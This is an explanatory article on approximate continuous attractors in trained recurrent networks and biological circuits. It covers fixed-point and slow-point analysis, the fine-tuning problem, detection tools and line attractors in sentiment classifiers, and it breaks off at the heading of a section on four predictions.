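# Approximate Continuous Attractors in Trained Neural Networks: How They Form, How They Are Detected and How Continuous They Are

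## Continuous attractors and why exact ones are fragile

A continuous attractor is a connected set of resting states of a neural network, shaped like a line, a ring or a surface. The network's activity returns to this set after a disturbance and can come to rest anywhere along it. Continuous attractors are the standard explanation for how a network can store a quantity that varies smoothly, such as an angle, a position or a running total. Neuroscientists developed the idea to explain how animals keep track of where their eyes and heads point, and machine-learning researchers later found similar structures in artificial networks that nobody had designed to contain them. An exact continuous attractor exists only if the connection strengths are exactly right, so real networks have approximate ones, in which the stored value drifts slowly along the line or ring. Whether the memory is useful depends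 on how fast it drifts.

### How a network with fixed weights remembers

An artificial neural network consists of units, each with a numerical activity, and of weights, which are the strengths of the connections between units. In a recurrent network the connections form loops, so the activity at one step feeds into the activity at the next. The list of all the activities at a given step is the hidden state. If h(t) stands for the hidden state and x(t) for the input, the network follows an update rule

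h(t+1) = F(h(t), x(t)),

and the weights determine F. Training adjusts the weights until the network performs some task. After that F stays the same, and only the hidden state changes.

A continuous attractor network has two kinds of memory, which Khona and Fiete (2021) distinguish in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*. The weights determine the states in which the network can settle, and they hold a long-term memory of whatever shaped them. The state the network currently occupies is a short-term memory, which lasts as long as the activity persists. Suppose a network adds up the numbers 3, 5 and 2. Its weights don't change, and the total of 10 exists only in the hidden state. For the total to survive a pause in the input, the update rule has to map the state that represents 10 onto itself. The same is true of the states that represent 9, 11 and 10.5.

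A state with this property is a fixed point: h* = F(h*, 0), with the input at zero. What happens near a fixed point depends on the Jacobian, the matrix J of derivatives of F, whose entry in row i and column j measures how much unit i's next activity changes when unit j's present activity changes a little. One update turns a small displacement δ into roughly Jδ. In certain characteristic directions, the eigenvectors, multiplication by J only rescales the displacement, and the scaling factor is the eigenvalue λ. After k updates the factor is λᵏ. So a displacement dies away if |λ| is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. If |λ| is exactly 1 it neither returns nor runs away, and the fixed point is marginally stable in that direction. (Some eigenvalues are complex numbers, and the displacement then rotates as well, but its size still follows |λ|.)

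The eigenvalue converts into a memory span, the time constant:

τ = 1 / |ln |λ||.

This follows from writing |λ|ᵏ as e^(−k/τ). After τ steps, a shrinking displacement has fallen to 1/e (about 37%) of its original size, and a growing one has increased by a factor of e. As |λ| approaches 1 from either side, τ goes to infinity. In *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019) used this formula to express a text-reading network's memory as a number of words.

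Neuroscientists usually write their models in continuous time, as dh/dt = f(h). A fixed point is then a state where f(h) = 0. A small displacement from it along an eigenvector with eigenvalue μ changes as e^(μt), so negative values of μ mean decay and the neutral eigenvalue is μ = 0. Sampling this system every Δt gives a discrete-time network with eigenvalue λ = e^(μΔt), which is 1 exactly when μ is 0.

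### A memory made of one unit

The smallest example has a single unit that feeds back onto itself with weight w:

x(t+1) = w x(t).

The unit's Jacobian is its weight w, which is also its eigenvalue. If w = 1, every value of x is a fixed point, so the unit holds any value it is given. For any other w, the only fixed point is zero.

| Weight w | Value left after 100 steps | Time constant (steps) |
|---|---|---|
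| 0.9 | 0.003% | 9.5 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 99.5 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 999.5 |
| 1 | 100% | infinite |
| 1.01 | 270% | 100.5 |

At w = 0.99 the value halves in about 69 steps, and at w = 1.01 it doubles in about 70. For the value to stay within 1% over 100 steps, the weight must be within about 0.0001 of 1. Over 1,000 steps, it must be within about 0.00001.

If the unit also receives an input u(t), so that x(t+1) = w x(t) + u(t), it keeps an exact running total of its inputs when w = 1. At w = 0.99 the total leaks, and an input from 69 steps ago counts half as much as one that has just arrived. Most model units also have a constant background input b. With w = 1 and b = 0.01, the value climbs by 1 every hundred steps and the unit has no resting state. Without other input, the unit therefore holds any value steady only if w = 1 and b = 0. *The autapse* (2000) found that the weight and background input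 also need precise tuning in a more realistic model, a spiking neuron with a synapse onto itself (an autapse). The neuron stores a graded value if its response is approximately linear and both its background input and the strength of the synapse are precisely tuned.

### Separate memories and continuous ones

The older model of memory in a recurrent network uses discrete attractors, a limited number of separate fixed points that each pull in nearby states. In the Hopfield network, the best-known example, a learning rule strengthens connections between units that are active together in a pattern, so that each stored pattern becomes a fixed point. Given part of a pattern, the network completes it by settling into the nearest stored one. Every eigenvalue at such a point is below 1 in magnitude. This makes the memory robust to small weight changes, which shift the point and its eigenvalues only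 slightly and leave the eigenvalues below 1.

Discrete attractors are poor at storing a continuous quantity. A network with eight evenly spaced fixed points around a circle could store an angle only to the nearest 45 degrees, with errors of up to 22.5 degrees. To hold any angle, it would need a closed loop of fixed points.

Ságodi, Martín-Sánchez and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Continuous Attractor*, give the formal definition. A manifold (a smooth line, ring or surface inside the space of possible states) is a continuous attractor if every state on it is a fixed point, and if those fixed points are marginally stable along the manifold and stable in the directions that lead off it. Their illustration has two units that inhibit each other:

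dx₁/dt = −x₁ + [1 − x₂]₊ and dx₂/dt = −x₂ + [1 − x₁]₊,

where [·]₊ replaces negative numbers by zero. As long as both activities lie between 0 and 1, adding the equations shows that the sum x₁ + x₂ always returns to 1, and subtracting them shows that the difference x₁ − x₂ never changes. The two eigenvalues are −2 and 0. The sum corrects itself, the difference is free to take any value, and the fixed points form a line segment.

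The shape of the attractor depends on the quantity the network represents. A line suits a total or an eye position, a ring suits an angle, and a plane suits two independent numbers. Khona and Fiete explain how a network of linear units forms lines and planes. Activity decays on its own, but the connections feed some of it back. It persists along any dimension of the state space where the feedback exactly cancels the decay, so cancellation along one dimension gives a line and along two gives a plane.

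Seung, in *Learning Continuous Attractors in Recurrent Networks*, compares a network's state to a ball rolling downhill. Discrete attractors are pits, and a continuous attractor is a trough with a perfectly level bottom. If the bottom is even slightly uneven, the ball still drops quickly into the trough but then creeps along it. Seung warns that "continuous attractor" is an idealization and that real networks have only the uneven trough, where the state creeps.

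### Bumps, eyes and compasses

The idea of a continuous attractor comes partly from neural field theory, which treats a strip of brain tissue as a continuum of neurons. *Dynamics of Pattern Formation in Lateral-Inhibition Type Neural Fields* (Amari, 1977) analyses a strip in which each neuron excites its near neighbours and inhibits those further away. A brief local stimulus can create a patch of activity, now usually called a bump, that outlasts the stimulus. Let W(a) be the net input that a patch of width a delivers to its own edges, and let h be the resting level, which is negative. If W(a) + h is positive, the neurons at the edges switch on and the patch widens; if it is negative, the patch narrows. The patch stops changing width where W(a) + h = 0, and that width is stable if further widening would make the sum negative. No similar process fixes the patch's position, because the connections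 depend only on the distance between neurons, so shifting a solution by any amount gives another solution.

Fung, Wong and Wu (2008), in *Dynamics of Neural Networks with Continuous Attractors*, solved a related model exactly and computed how strongly feedback sustains each kind of distortion of the bump. Feedback preserves half of a change in width and a quarter of a skew, so both die out within a few of the network's basic time constants. It fully preserves a shift in position, which has a feedback eigenvalue of exactly 1, so the shift does not decay.

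The brain moves the eyes with brief velocity commands, yet the eyes stay where they land, so some circuit must add up the commands and hold the result. That circuit is the neural integrator of the brainstem and cerebellum. In *How the brain keeps the eyes still* (1996), Seung reinterpreted recordings from it as evidence that its persistent activity patterns form an attractive line of fixed points, produced by precisely tuned positive feedback.

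A network that represents heading needs a ring of states. Rats have head-direction cells, each of which fires when the head points in one particular direction, wherever the animal is. In *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction*, Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues placed such cells on a circle, with excitation between neighbours and inhibition between distant cells, so that the only stable state is a single cluster of active cells. Two other groups of cells, one for left turns and one for right, fire only when they receive input from both the cluster and the balance organs of the inner ear. When the rat turns right, the right-turn cells at the cluster's position excite the head-direction cells just beyond it, which shifts the cluster that way. A faster turn gives stronger input and a faster shift. Skaggs and colleagues acknowledged that errors would build up without landmarks,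 and head-direction cells in real rats do drift in the dark.

The biological evidence has since become much stronger. Chen, Hua and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous attractor dynamics in spatial navigation*, review recordings in which a bump of activity follows a fly's heading, and others in which the activity of rodent grid cells, which fire at regularly spaced places, traces out a doughnut-shaped surface. Khona and Fiete consider it settled that brains build and use attractors of this kind.

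### The fine-tuning problem

The need for exactly right weights is called the fine-tuning problem. In *Fine-Tuning and the Stability of Recurrent Neural Networks*, MacNeil and Eliasmith (2011) report that the eye integrator's weights must be within 1% of the theoretical ideal to match the stability of real eyes. The one-unit memory helps explain this figure. In continuous time, if its activity leaks away with time constant T and feeds back with strength w, its effective time constant is T/(1 − w). With the 100-millisecond synapses of their model, feedback of 0.99, which is 1% below the ideal of 1, gives an effective time constant of 10 seconds. Feedback that is slightly too weak lets the eyes drift back to the centre, and feedback that is slightly too strong drives them away from it.

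Nonlinear units make this requirement stricter, because feedback must then cancel decay separately at every point on the line. MacNeil and Eliasmith modelled the goldfish integrator with 40 neurons and computed the best weights by least squares. The population still represented eye position with a typical error of 0.134 degrees over a range of 100 degrees, so the balance could not be perfect at every eye position. The design in *Stability of the Memory Eye Position in a Recurrent Network* relied on one nonlinearity, the firing threshold, to compensate for another, saturation. The resulting line of states still had a very small drift, so it was also only an approximate attractor.

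Ring attractors avoid part of this problem. In the model that Fung and colleagues solved, the symmetry of the connections keeps the position eigenvalue at 1 for any strength of inhibition that allows a bump to form. But Khona and Fiete note that enough damage to the symmetry breaks the ring into separate attractors, and Skaggs and colleagues expected large asymmetries to leave strong attractors at a few points on the circle. Wiring with the irregularities of a real brain also loses the protection against uniform changes in connection strength. For networks trained on the wiring of the fly's compass, *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (2026) describes an eigenvalue that has to be tuned close to 1 and that a uniform change in the weights moves away from 1.

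Ságodi and colleagues state the general result that continuous attractors are structurally unstable. Almost any change to the update rule, however small, destroys the continuum of fixed points, though a slow manifold can survive in its place. Brains undergo such changes constantly because synapses fluctuate and learning alters them. *Continuous attractors and oculomotor control* concluded that a brain could maintain a continuous attractor only by continually readjusting its synapses.

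An artificial network's weights are usually frozen after training, so the difficulty is learning the right ones. Training on a memory task reduces an error measured over a limited number of steps. A unit with w = 0.9999 loses 1% of its value in 100 steps, so on a 100-step task its error is almost as low as that of a perfect memory, and moving w closer to 1 would reduce it very little. In an early example, Seung trained a network to fill in missing patches of handwritten digits, running its feedback loop for only one or two rounds per image, and found that the trained network had many eigenvalues close to 1. He argued that training should shape a manifold that the network's state approaches quickly and drifts along slowly, and that the exact locations of the true fixed points did not matter.

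When training alone sets the weights, a network may acquire a slow line, as Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in their text-reading networks. *Divisive Normalization Shapes Low-Rank Slow Manifolds for Continuous Working Memory* (2026) reports that LSTMs and GRUs, two widely used recurrent designs, often break the continuum into separate points. A network may also do the task without any attractor. In *Learning Discrete Successor Transitions in Continuous Attractor Networks* (2026), networks that learned by local rules and faced only short tests settled on shortcuts that scored well but had no persistent dynamics. Attractor dynamics appeared only when the training enforced stability over long stretches without input.

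## Finding slow points: the flip-flop and moving-average networks

Some networks score well on a memory task by a shortcut, without a continuous attractor, so researchers search the trained network for states in which its activity barely changes. In *Opening the Black Box*, Sussillo and Barak (2013) introduced the method that most of them use and tried it on networks trained for three small tasks. One task requires the network to store eight separate memories and another requires it to store two continuous values, so the search can be compared on discrete and continuous memory.

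### Minimising the speed of the state

Sussillo and Barak's networks run in continuous time,

dx/dt = F(x),

where x is the hidden state and F(x) is its velocity. (In the previous section F was the rule that gives the next state. For a network that runs in steps, the velocity is the next state minus the present one.) Each unit's activity decays on its own while the other units drive it:

dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ + Σₖ Wᵢₖ tanh(xₖ) + input.

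Here W holds the weights, and tanh is an S-shaped function that keeps each unit's output between −1 and 1.

A simulation of such a network settles into its stable fixed points, and a simulation run backwards in time settles into points that repel in every direction. Simulation in either direction misses the saddles, which attract in some directions and repel in others. Sussillo and Barak instead minimised a single number, half the squared speed of the state:

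q(x) = ½ |F(x)|².

This number is zero at every kind of fixed point and nowhere else, and small wherever the state moves slowly. The search has five steps.

1. Run the trained network on its task, record the hidden states it passes through, and pick some of them at random as starting points.
2. Hold the input constant, usually at zero. From each starting point, let a numerical optimiser change x so that q falls. The weights stay as they are.
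3. Keep the points where q ends up below a threshold. An optimiser that runs until q stops falling finds fixed points and other local minima of q. One that stops as soon as q passes the threshold finds slow points, which need not be minima at all.
4. Compute the Jacobian at each point, and from it the eigenvalues and eigenvectors.
5. Plot the points, together with the network's trajectories, on the first two or three principal components of its activity.

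Principal component analysis finds the direction in which a cloud of points varies most, then the direction at right angles to it with the most remaining variation, and so on. A plot along the first three directions shows a 1,000-dimensional cloud in three dimensions, but leaves out any variation along the other 997.

The optimiser minimises q without following the network's own dynamics, so it can converge to a saddle that the network's state would move away from. It can also get stuck, because q usually has many separate minima, so the search needs many starting points.

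### Why slow points are informative

The eigenvalues describe motion near a point only if the dynamics there are nearly linear. For a small displacement δ from a point x*, the velocity is

F(x* + δ) = F(x*) + Jδ + terms in δ² and higher powers.

A linear description works where Jδ is larger than both the constant F(x*) and the squared terms. At a fixed point the constant is zero, so the description always works in some region around the point. At a slow point the constant is small but not zero. Suppose it has size 0.001, J roughly preserves lengths, and the squared term is ½δ². Then the linear description works for displacements of size between 0.001 and 2, and fails only very close to the point or far from it.

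Sussillo and Barak's sine-wave task was a hard test of this condition. They trained a network of 200 units to produce a sine wave at one of 51 frequencies, selected by a constant input. For each input, the search found a fixed point in the middle of the oscillation, far from the states the network visited. The linear term was still at least twice as large as the squared term along all 51 trajectories, and the eigenvalues at the fixed points closely predicted the frequencies.

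Along a continuous attractor, however, J has a neutral eigenvalue and Jδ is itself almost zero, so the linear term barely pulls the state back. The constant and squared terms determine which way the state drifts and how fast.

The gradient of q is JᵀF, the transposed Jacobian times the velocity, and at a minimum it must vanish. That can happen in three ways:

- The velocity F is zero. The point is a fixed point, and q has its lowest possible value.
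- The whole Jacobian is zero, and the second derivatives of F have the right signs. This is rare in a large network, because every entry has to vanish at once.
- The velocity is not zero, but Jᵀ maps it to zero. Sussillo and Barak found that this is the most common kind of local minimum in recurrent networks. They call a minimum where the state still moves a ghost, since it often marks a place where a fixed point would appear if the parameters changed slightly.

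At a ghost, the Jacobian always has an eigenvalue of exactly 0, the neutral value in continuous time, so a single neutral eigenvalue at an isolated ghost is not evidence of a continuous attractor.

Sussillo and Barak illustrate a ghost with two variables:

dx₁/dt = x₂ − x₁² − ¼ − a and dx₂/dt = x₁ − x₂.

When a is negative, there are two fixed points, a saddle and a stable one. They merge at a = 0 and vanish when a is positive, but q keeps a minimum of a²/4 at the point (½, ½ + a/2). The eigenvalues there are 0 and −2. States from a wide area quickly converge to a common path and then move slowly along it. For small positive a, passing through the bottleneck takes about 2π/√a units of time. At a = 0.0001 that is about 630 units, much longer than the decay in the fast direction, though the state never stops there.

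### Eight separate memories

The flip-flop network has three inputs and three outputs. Each input is zero except for brief pulses of +1 or −1 at random times, and each output must hold the sign of the latest pulse on its own input while ignoring the other two inputs. The network must remember which of eight combinations of signs is current. Sussillo and Barak trained a randomly connected network of 1,000 units by adjusting only its output weights. Because the outputs feed back into the network, this also changed its internal dynamics.

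They took 600 starting states from trajectories that covered all the transitions between memories, and the search ended at 26 distinct fixed points:

| Fixed points | Unstable directions | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | The eight memories |
| 16 | 1 | Saddles between neighbouring memories |
| 2 | 4 | No obvious use |

In a plot of the first three principal components, the memories are arranged like the corners of a cube, and a single pulse moves the state along an edge. There are more saddles than the cube's 12 edges, so some pairs of memories have more than one saddle between them. The saddles formed during training rather than by design. To test whether the network uses them, Sussillo and Barak increased the pulse for the transition from (−1, −1, −1) to (1, −1, −1) in small steps from 0 to 1. Small pulses left the memory unchanged. As the pulse grew, the trajectory passed closer to the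 saddle until it crossed to the new memory, so the saddle acts as the threshold for switching.

*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) compared several recurrent architectures trained on the same task. All of them converged on very similar arrangements of fixed points, so the result does not depend on one architecture.

### An approximate plane

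In the moving-average task, pulses of random size between −1 and 1 arrive 5 to 30 seconds apart, and the network has to output the average of the last two. It must therefore store two continuous values. When a new pulse arrives, the network has to replace the older value with the more recent one and store the new pulse as the most recent. The network needs each value until two more pulses have arrived, so it may have to hold a value for up to a minute. A designer would probably store the two values on a plane of fixed points.

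Sussillo and Barak trained all the weights of a 100-unit network to a mean squared error of about 10⁻⁷. They then searched for slow points at many thresholds on q, from 10⁻¹⁹ to 10⁻⁴, with 200 attempts at each. The points with q below 10⁻⁴ form a two-dimensional surface. At each point, two eigenvalues are approximately zero and the other 98 correspond to directions in which displacements decay quickly. The network therefore has one neutral direction for each value it must store.

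The surface only approximates a plane attractor, because the search found only two points on it slow enough to count as fixed. One attracts in both directions along the surface, and the other attracts in one direction and repels in the other. Even these two may be ghosts rather than true fixed points, since q is about 10⁻²¹ there and an optimiser can stall where q is so flat, but at that speed the difference has no practical consequences. Sussillo and Barak also started the network at slow points with q below 10⁻⁷ and ran it for 1,000 seconds without input. The states flowed along the surface in a pattern set by the two fixed points, but they hardly move during an ordinary trial, which lasts about 30 seconds.

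The thresholds are easier to judge as speeds. Since q is half the squared speed, the speed is √(2q). If the unit of time in the network's equations is one second, a state with q = 10⁻⁴ moves 0.014 units per second, or 0.85 units in a minute, on a surface only a few units across. At q = 10⁻⁷ it moves 0.027 units in a minute, and at q = 10⁻¹⁰ less than 0.001. This network's output error is so small that the states it uses must either drift far more slowly than the loosest threshold allows or drift in directions that don't affect the output.

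Sussillo and Barak also tested whether the slow points account for the computation. They collected 2,000 slow points with q just below 10⁻¹⁰ and built a substitute system that at each moment followed the linear dynamics of the nearest slow point. They let the real network process a pulse for one second, then ran both systems for 20 seconds. The substitute placed the new pulse accurately, with a mean squared difference from the real network of 0.0067. It was worse at shifting the older value, with a difference of 0.074, or a typical error of about 0.27 for pulses that range from −1 to 1. Their threshold for q was a compromise, because a stricter one makes each linear description more accurate but leaves more of the surface uncovered.

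Finally, they damaged the network by adding random numbers to its recurrent weights. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.006 shortened the memory on the surface and made the output drift visibly, though the mean squared error stayed below 0.01 on average. The search still found the surface in about the same place, but with higher values of q everywhere and a new fixed point detached from it.

### What would show a continuous attractor

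The two networks suggest four tests, and each has a way of giving a false positive.

| Test | How to run it | What can pass without being a continuous attractor |
|---|---|---|
| The slow points fill a line, ring or surface | Lower the threshold in steps and see whether gaps open | Closely spaced separate fixed points |
| There is one near-neutral eigenvalue per stored dimension, then a clear gap | Compute the Jacobian at many slow points | Isolated fixed points with weak restoring forces; a single ghost |
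| The state returns quickly after a push off the manifold | Displace the state and run the network | Any fast attracting structure, including a limit cycle |
| The state barely moves along the manifold | Run the network without input for longer than the task lasts | A manifold that drifts on a longer time scale still |

The eigenvalue test needs to be used alongside the other tests. In *Reverse engineering recurrent neural networks with Jacobian switching linear dynamical systems*, Smith, Linderman and Sussillo (2021) trained a gated network on a version of the flip-flop task with a method that also pushes the network towards simple linear behaviour. The network stored the eight memories in eight fixed points, each typically with two or three eigenvalues within 0.025 of 1, the neutral value for a network that runs in steps. An eigenvalue of 0.975 gives a time constant of about 40 steps. The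 memories are discrete by design, yet the eigenvalues at any one fixed point look much like those of a continuous attractor.

Pushing the network's state along the manifold is as informative as pushing it off the manifold. On a continuous attractor, the effect of a push along the manifold persists, as *Persistent learning signals and working memory without continuous attractors* (2023) notes. If the state instead drifts slowly back to its old position, the manifold contains separate stable fixed points.

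A useful test also sets in advance how much faster activity must return to the attractor than drift along it. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* preregistered such a rule. A network counted as a ring attractor if its activity formed a ring in the top two principal components and returned to that ring more than five times faster than it drifted along it. Of the 36 trained networks, 31 passed.

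For brains, Khona and Fiete set a stricter standard. They consider low-dimensional activity and quick return after a disturbance necessary but not sufficient, because a circuit can show both without any attractor of its own. If a few signals from elsewhere drive many neurons, those neurons can only reach a low-dimensional set of states, and any other pattern vanishes at once because nothing sustains it. The decisive evidence is that the same set of states persists when the inputs change or disappear, for instance during sleep. If the circuit also adds up its inputs, equal changes in the outside variable should correspond to equal distances along the manifold. Testing an artificial network is much easier because a researcher can set its input to zero.

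### Where the search misleads

A finite threshold cannot distinguish a continuum from a row of closely spaced fixed points. Take a state that moves round a ring of radius 1 with angular speed

dθ/dt = −0.0001 sin(8θ).

The ring has eight stable points and eight unstable ones between them. But q never exceeds 5 × 10⁻⁹ on the ring, so a search with a threshold of 10⁻⁸ accepts every state there. A stored angle moves by at most 0.6 degrees in 100 units of time, but after 10,000 units nearly every angle has moved to the nearest stable point. The search also accepts the ghost with a = 0.0001, where the minimum of q is 2.5 × 10⁻⁹, although that system has no fixed point.

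There is no agreed threshold on q for calling a point slow. Maheswaranathan and colleagues used 10⁻⁸ to find about 500 slow points along a curve in each of their text-reading networks, and other thresholds gave similar results. *JEDI* (2026) used 10⁻¹⁵ for a network trained on a memory task and 10⁻⁹ for a model of recordings from motor cortex. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) used 10⁻¹⁰, with a version of q that leaves out the factor of ½. The same threshold can also be stricter in one network than in another, because q sums over all the units and depends on whether time is measured in seconds or steps. Converting the threshold into a distance moved over the length of the task, relative to the size of the manifold, would make results easier to compare.

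The slow points a search finds also depend on its starting states. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching* started each search from the average activity of one rhythm and five slightly disturbed copies of it, which may be enough to find a nearby fixed point but could not map a surface. *How recurrent networks implement contextual processing in sentiment analysis* (2020) started from 10,000 states that its networks visited while reading, and aimed to find all slow points, whether or not they were local minima. Even a large sample gives biased results when the threshold is loose, because the optimiser stops close to where it started. If the visited states lie along a line, the slow points will too.

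A strict threshold causes the opposite error. The optimiser slides along the slow manifold to its few true fixed points, so a working continuous memory looks discrete. *Implementing Inductive bias for different navigation tasks through diverse RNN attractors* (2020) describes this problem in networks that track position, where a search may find only the most stable parts of a plane. The study therefore ran the network for a limited number of extra steps instead of minimising q. Position decoding from the resulting states began to worsen after about 25 extra steps, because longer runs led to fixed points unrelated to the task. Ságodi and colleagues also locate their slow manifolds from simulated trajectories.

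A smooth curve in the principal components is even weaker evidence of a continuous attractor. A network with no recurrent connections will trace one if its input changes gradually from one value to another, but its activity will vanish when the input stops. The curve shows which states the network has visited, not what the network would do if left in one of them without input. Fitting a model to recordings can also create attractors that the recorded circuit does not have.

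The usual mathematical justification for linearising also doesn't cover continuous attractors. Smith and colleagues point out that this justification, the Hartman–Grobman theorem, applies only to hyperbolic fixed points, meaning those without a neutral eigenvalue. Near such points, the full dynamics have the same qualitative form as the linear ones. A continuous attractor has a neutral eigenvalue by definition. Smith and colleagues add that this hasn't caused much trouble in practice. That is plausible for predictions over a few steps, but the linear approximation may still be wrong about where a state on the manifold will end up.

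### Newer tools

Many researchers now run the search with FixedPointFinder, a toolbox that Golub and Sussillo released in 2018, and *JEDI* used a modified version. The toolbox makes the method easier to apply, but the user still chooses the thresholds and starting states.

Smith and colleagues aimed to remove the separate search for fixed points. They train the recurrent network together with a second system that has its own hidden state and moves linearly around a reference point, which a small additional network picks from the current state. The training objective has four parts. Two require each system to do the task, one requires the reference point to be nearly a fixed point of the recurrent network, and one keeps the linear system close to the recurrent one. After training, every state comes with a reference point, so there is no need to guess which fixed point to linearise around.

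On the flip-flop task this cut the relative error of the linear description from 0.290 to 0.036. On a task where the network had to add up one of two noisy streams of numbers and ignore the other, the error fell from 0.385 to 0.009. The comparison favoured the older method, which restarted from the network's true state at every step because its errors otherwise built up until it diverged, while the newer linear system ran without restarts. On the adding task, the newer system had one eigenvalue of 1 and decayed rapidly in the other directions, as expected of a line attractor.

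A drawback is that co-training can change the network under study. On the flip-flop task, it replaced the usual fixed points with the eight nearly neutral ones described above, even when Smith and colleagues began from the weights of an ordinary trained network. On the adding task, the arrangement of fixed points did not change dramatically. A researcher who wants to know whether ordinary training produces continuous attractors should therefore still examine a network trained without co-training.

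Networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, x), allow an exact search for fixed points. Such a network is piecewise linear, so for a given set of active units the update is z → Mz + h, with a fixed matrix M and a constant vector h, and the only possible fixed point is (I − M)⁻¹h. This point is a fixed point of the network if it activates exactly the assumed units. The difficulty is the number of combinations of active units, which is already about a million for 20 units. *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training* (2023) introduced SCYFI, an algorithm that finds fixed points and cycles exactly, often in time that grows only linearly. *Inferring stochastic low-rank recurrent neural networks from neural data* (2024) uses the fact that a network with low-rank weights, whose connections act along only a few dimensions, can reach only some of the combinations. Its exact method found all 17 fixed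 points of one network, while an approximate method with the same number of matrix inversions generally missed some.

In this setting, a line attractor exists only if I − M has no inverse, so that the fixed-point equation has a line of solutions. The two mutually inhibiting units in the previous section are an example. Training almost never meets this condition exactly, so a search for exact fixed points on an approximate line attractor returns a few isolated points and misses the slow regions between them.

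The points are connected by manifolds that run between them. A saddle's unstable manifold consists of the states along trajectories that lead away from it, and its stable manifold consists of the states that converge to it. *Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) computes both kinds. The algorithm starts from a saddle found by SCYFI. In the linear region containing the saddle, the eigenvectors give the manifold exactly. The algorithm samples points on this piece, moves them forwards or backwards in time into the neighbouring linear regions, fits a flat or curved piece there, and repeats. In a network of 15 units trained to choose between two options, the stable manifold of a saddle formed the boundary between the choices. The two stable states were 0.34 and 0.32 away from this boundary, so neither choice was much easier to disrupt than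 the other.

On a ring where stable points and saddles alternate, the unstable manifolds of the saddles make up the ring, so the algorithm could in principle trace all of it. Eisenmann and colleagues note that the algorithm cannot construct manifolds that chaotic dynamics have folded into fractals, that the computation it needs can grow exponentially in the worst case, and that it depends on an earlier search having found all the saddles. It also requires every state to have only one possible predecessor, which they enforce with an extra penalty during training.

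Marraffa, Krause and colleagues (2025), in *Data-Driven Reduced Modeling of Recurrent Neural Networks*, object to using slow points at all, because they consider the thresholds subjective and the linear descriptions around slow points invalid. They begin with a known fixed point and choose its slowest directions. Under mild conditions on the eigenvalues, there is a unique smoothest surface that is tangent to those directions at the fixed point and that trajectories starting on it never leave. This surface is called a spectral submanifold. The researchers fit its shape and a polynomial equation for the motion on it to simulated trajectories, which reduces a network of 100 or more units to one or two variables.

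Marraffa and colleagues used this method to re-examine two networks that others had described as continuous attractors. In a network of 100 units that makes decisions according to context, the supposed line attractor turned out to be a one-dimensional slow manifold leading to a single stable fixed point. In a network of 256 units that holds an angle in memory, the supposed ring attractor was a closed loop with one stable and one unstable fixed point, joined by two slow paths. Given enough time, almost any stored angle would drift to the stable point. The researchers stress that such a loop survives small changes in the weights, unlike a true ring of fixed points, and suggest that this explains why ring-shaped memories appear so often in trained networks.

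This conflicts less with Sussillo and Barak's account than it first appears to, because the slow points describe what the network does during a trial, while the reduced model describes where it would eventually settle. To judge how good the memory is, one needs the drift over the trial, which a list of final states does not give.

### Testing for a ring

Visual inspection works for a ring that fits in two or three dimensions. For other shapes, researchers use persistent homology, which measures the holes in a cloud of points. *Impact of leaky dynamics on predictive path integration accuracy* (2026) applied it to trained networks that track position by summing their movements. In effect, the method grows a ball around each point. As the balls expand, separate clumps merge, loops form and later fill in, and hollow cavities open and close. The method records the scale at which each feature appears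 and disappears. Features that last over a wide range of scales are probably part of the shape, and the rest are probably noise. A ring has one clump and one long-lasting loop. A torus, the surface of a doughnut, has one clump, two loops and one cavity.

Analysis of this kind revealed a torus, or doughnut shape, in the activity of grid cells and a ring in the activity of head-direction cells. But according to *The role of oscillations in grid cells' toroidal topology* (2025), it can miss a torus when the data are imperfect. It can also give a false positive, because a sphere with two circles attached has the same count of loops and cavities as a torus, as Ivshina, Anikeeva and Zhou (2025) show in *Doughnut or Mickey Mouse?*. Their remedy, persistent cup-length, also checks whether the two loops combine to produce the cavity, as they do on a torus. On 2,000 artificial points from a torus with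 radii of 5 and 2, it detected the torus every time when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.2 or less. At 0.3, the detection rate rose from 0% when the calculation used 150 of the points to 80% when it used 250.

Persistent homology can give a different result from other tests on the same network. In a pilot study for the fly-compass work, networks with real wiring held their heading on a visibly round ring, with a radius that varied by 0.17, but persistent homology did not classify it as a ring.

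A more basic limit of the method is that it measures the shape of a set of states but not how the states move. The activity of a network that produces a steady sine wave follows a closed loop, so it can pass the test for a ring even though the network stores no angle. *CANNs* (He, Tuerhong and colleagues, 2026) provides a toolkit that computes the topology of recorded activity, with shuffled data as a control, and also searches model networks for slow points.

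## Sentiment classifiers that sum evidence along a line

A sentiment classifier reads a review and predicts whether it is positive or negative. This binary output does not explicitly call for a continuous memory, yet Maheswaranathan and colleagues found an approximate line attractor in almost every recurrent network they trained on the task. The position along the line served as a running total of positive and negative evidence.

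The researchers trained plain recurrent networks, LSTMs, GRUs and update-gate networks. The last three are gated, meaning that at each step they compute how much of the old state to keep and how much to overwrite. Each kind was trained separately on three collections: 50,000 strongly worded film reviews from IMDB, 500,000 user reviews from Yelp, and 11,855 sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. A network reads one token, roughly a word, per step. After the last token, a readout multiplies each unit's activity by a weight and sums the results, and the sign of the sum is the prediction. For each kind of network and each collection, the researchers analysed the network that performed best on held-out reviews.

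They also trained a bag-of-words classifier, which gives every word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. A perfect line attractor on which each word always had the same effect would compute exactly this sum.

| Test accuracy (%) | Yelp | IMDB | Stanford Sentiment Treebank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 93.37 | 88.53 | 79.74 |
| Plain | 92.96 | 87.08 | 78.09 |
| Update-gate | 95.67 | 87.96 | 77.74 |
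| GRU | 95.84 | 86.86 | 80.25 |
| LSTM | 95.05 | 86.93 | 80.09 |

The best network beats a simple sum of word weights by 2.5 percentage points on Yelp and by half a point on the Treebank, and on IMDB the sum beats all four networks. Adding up word weights is therefore enough to reach most of the networks' accuracy, so the networks probably do something similar.

### Four predictions and their tests

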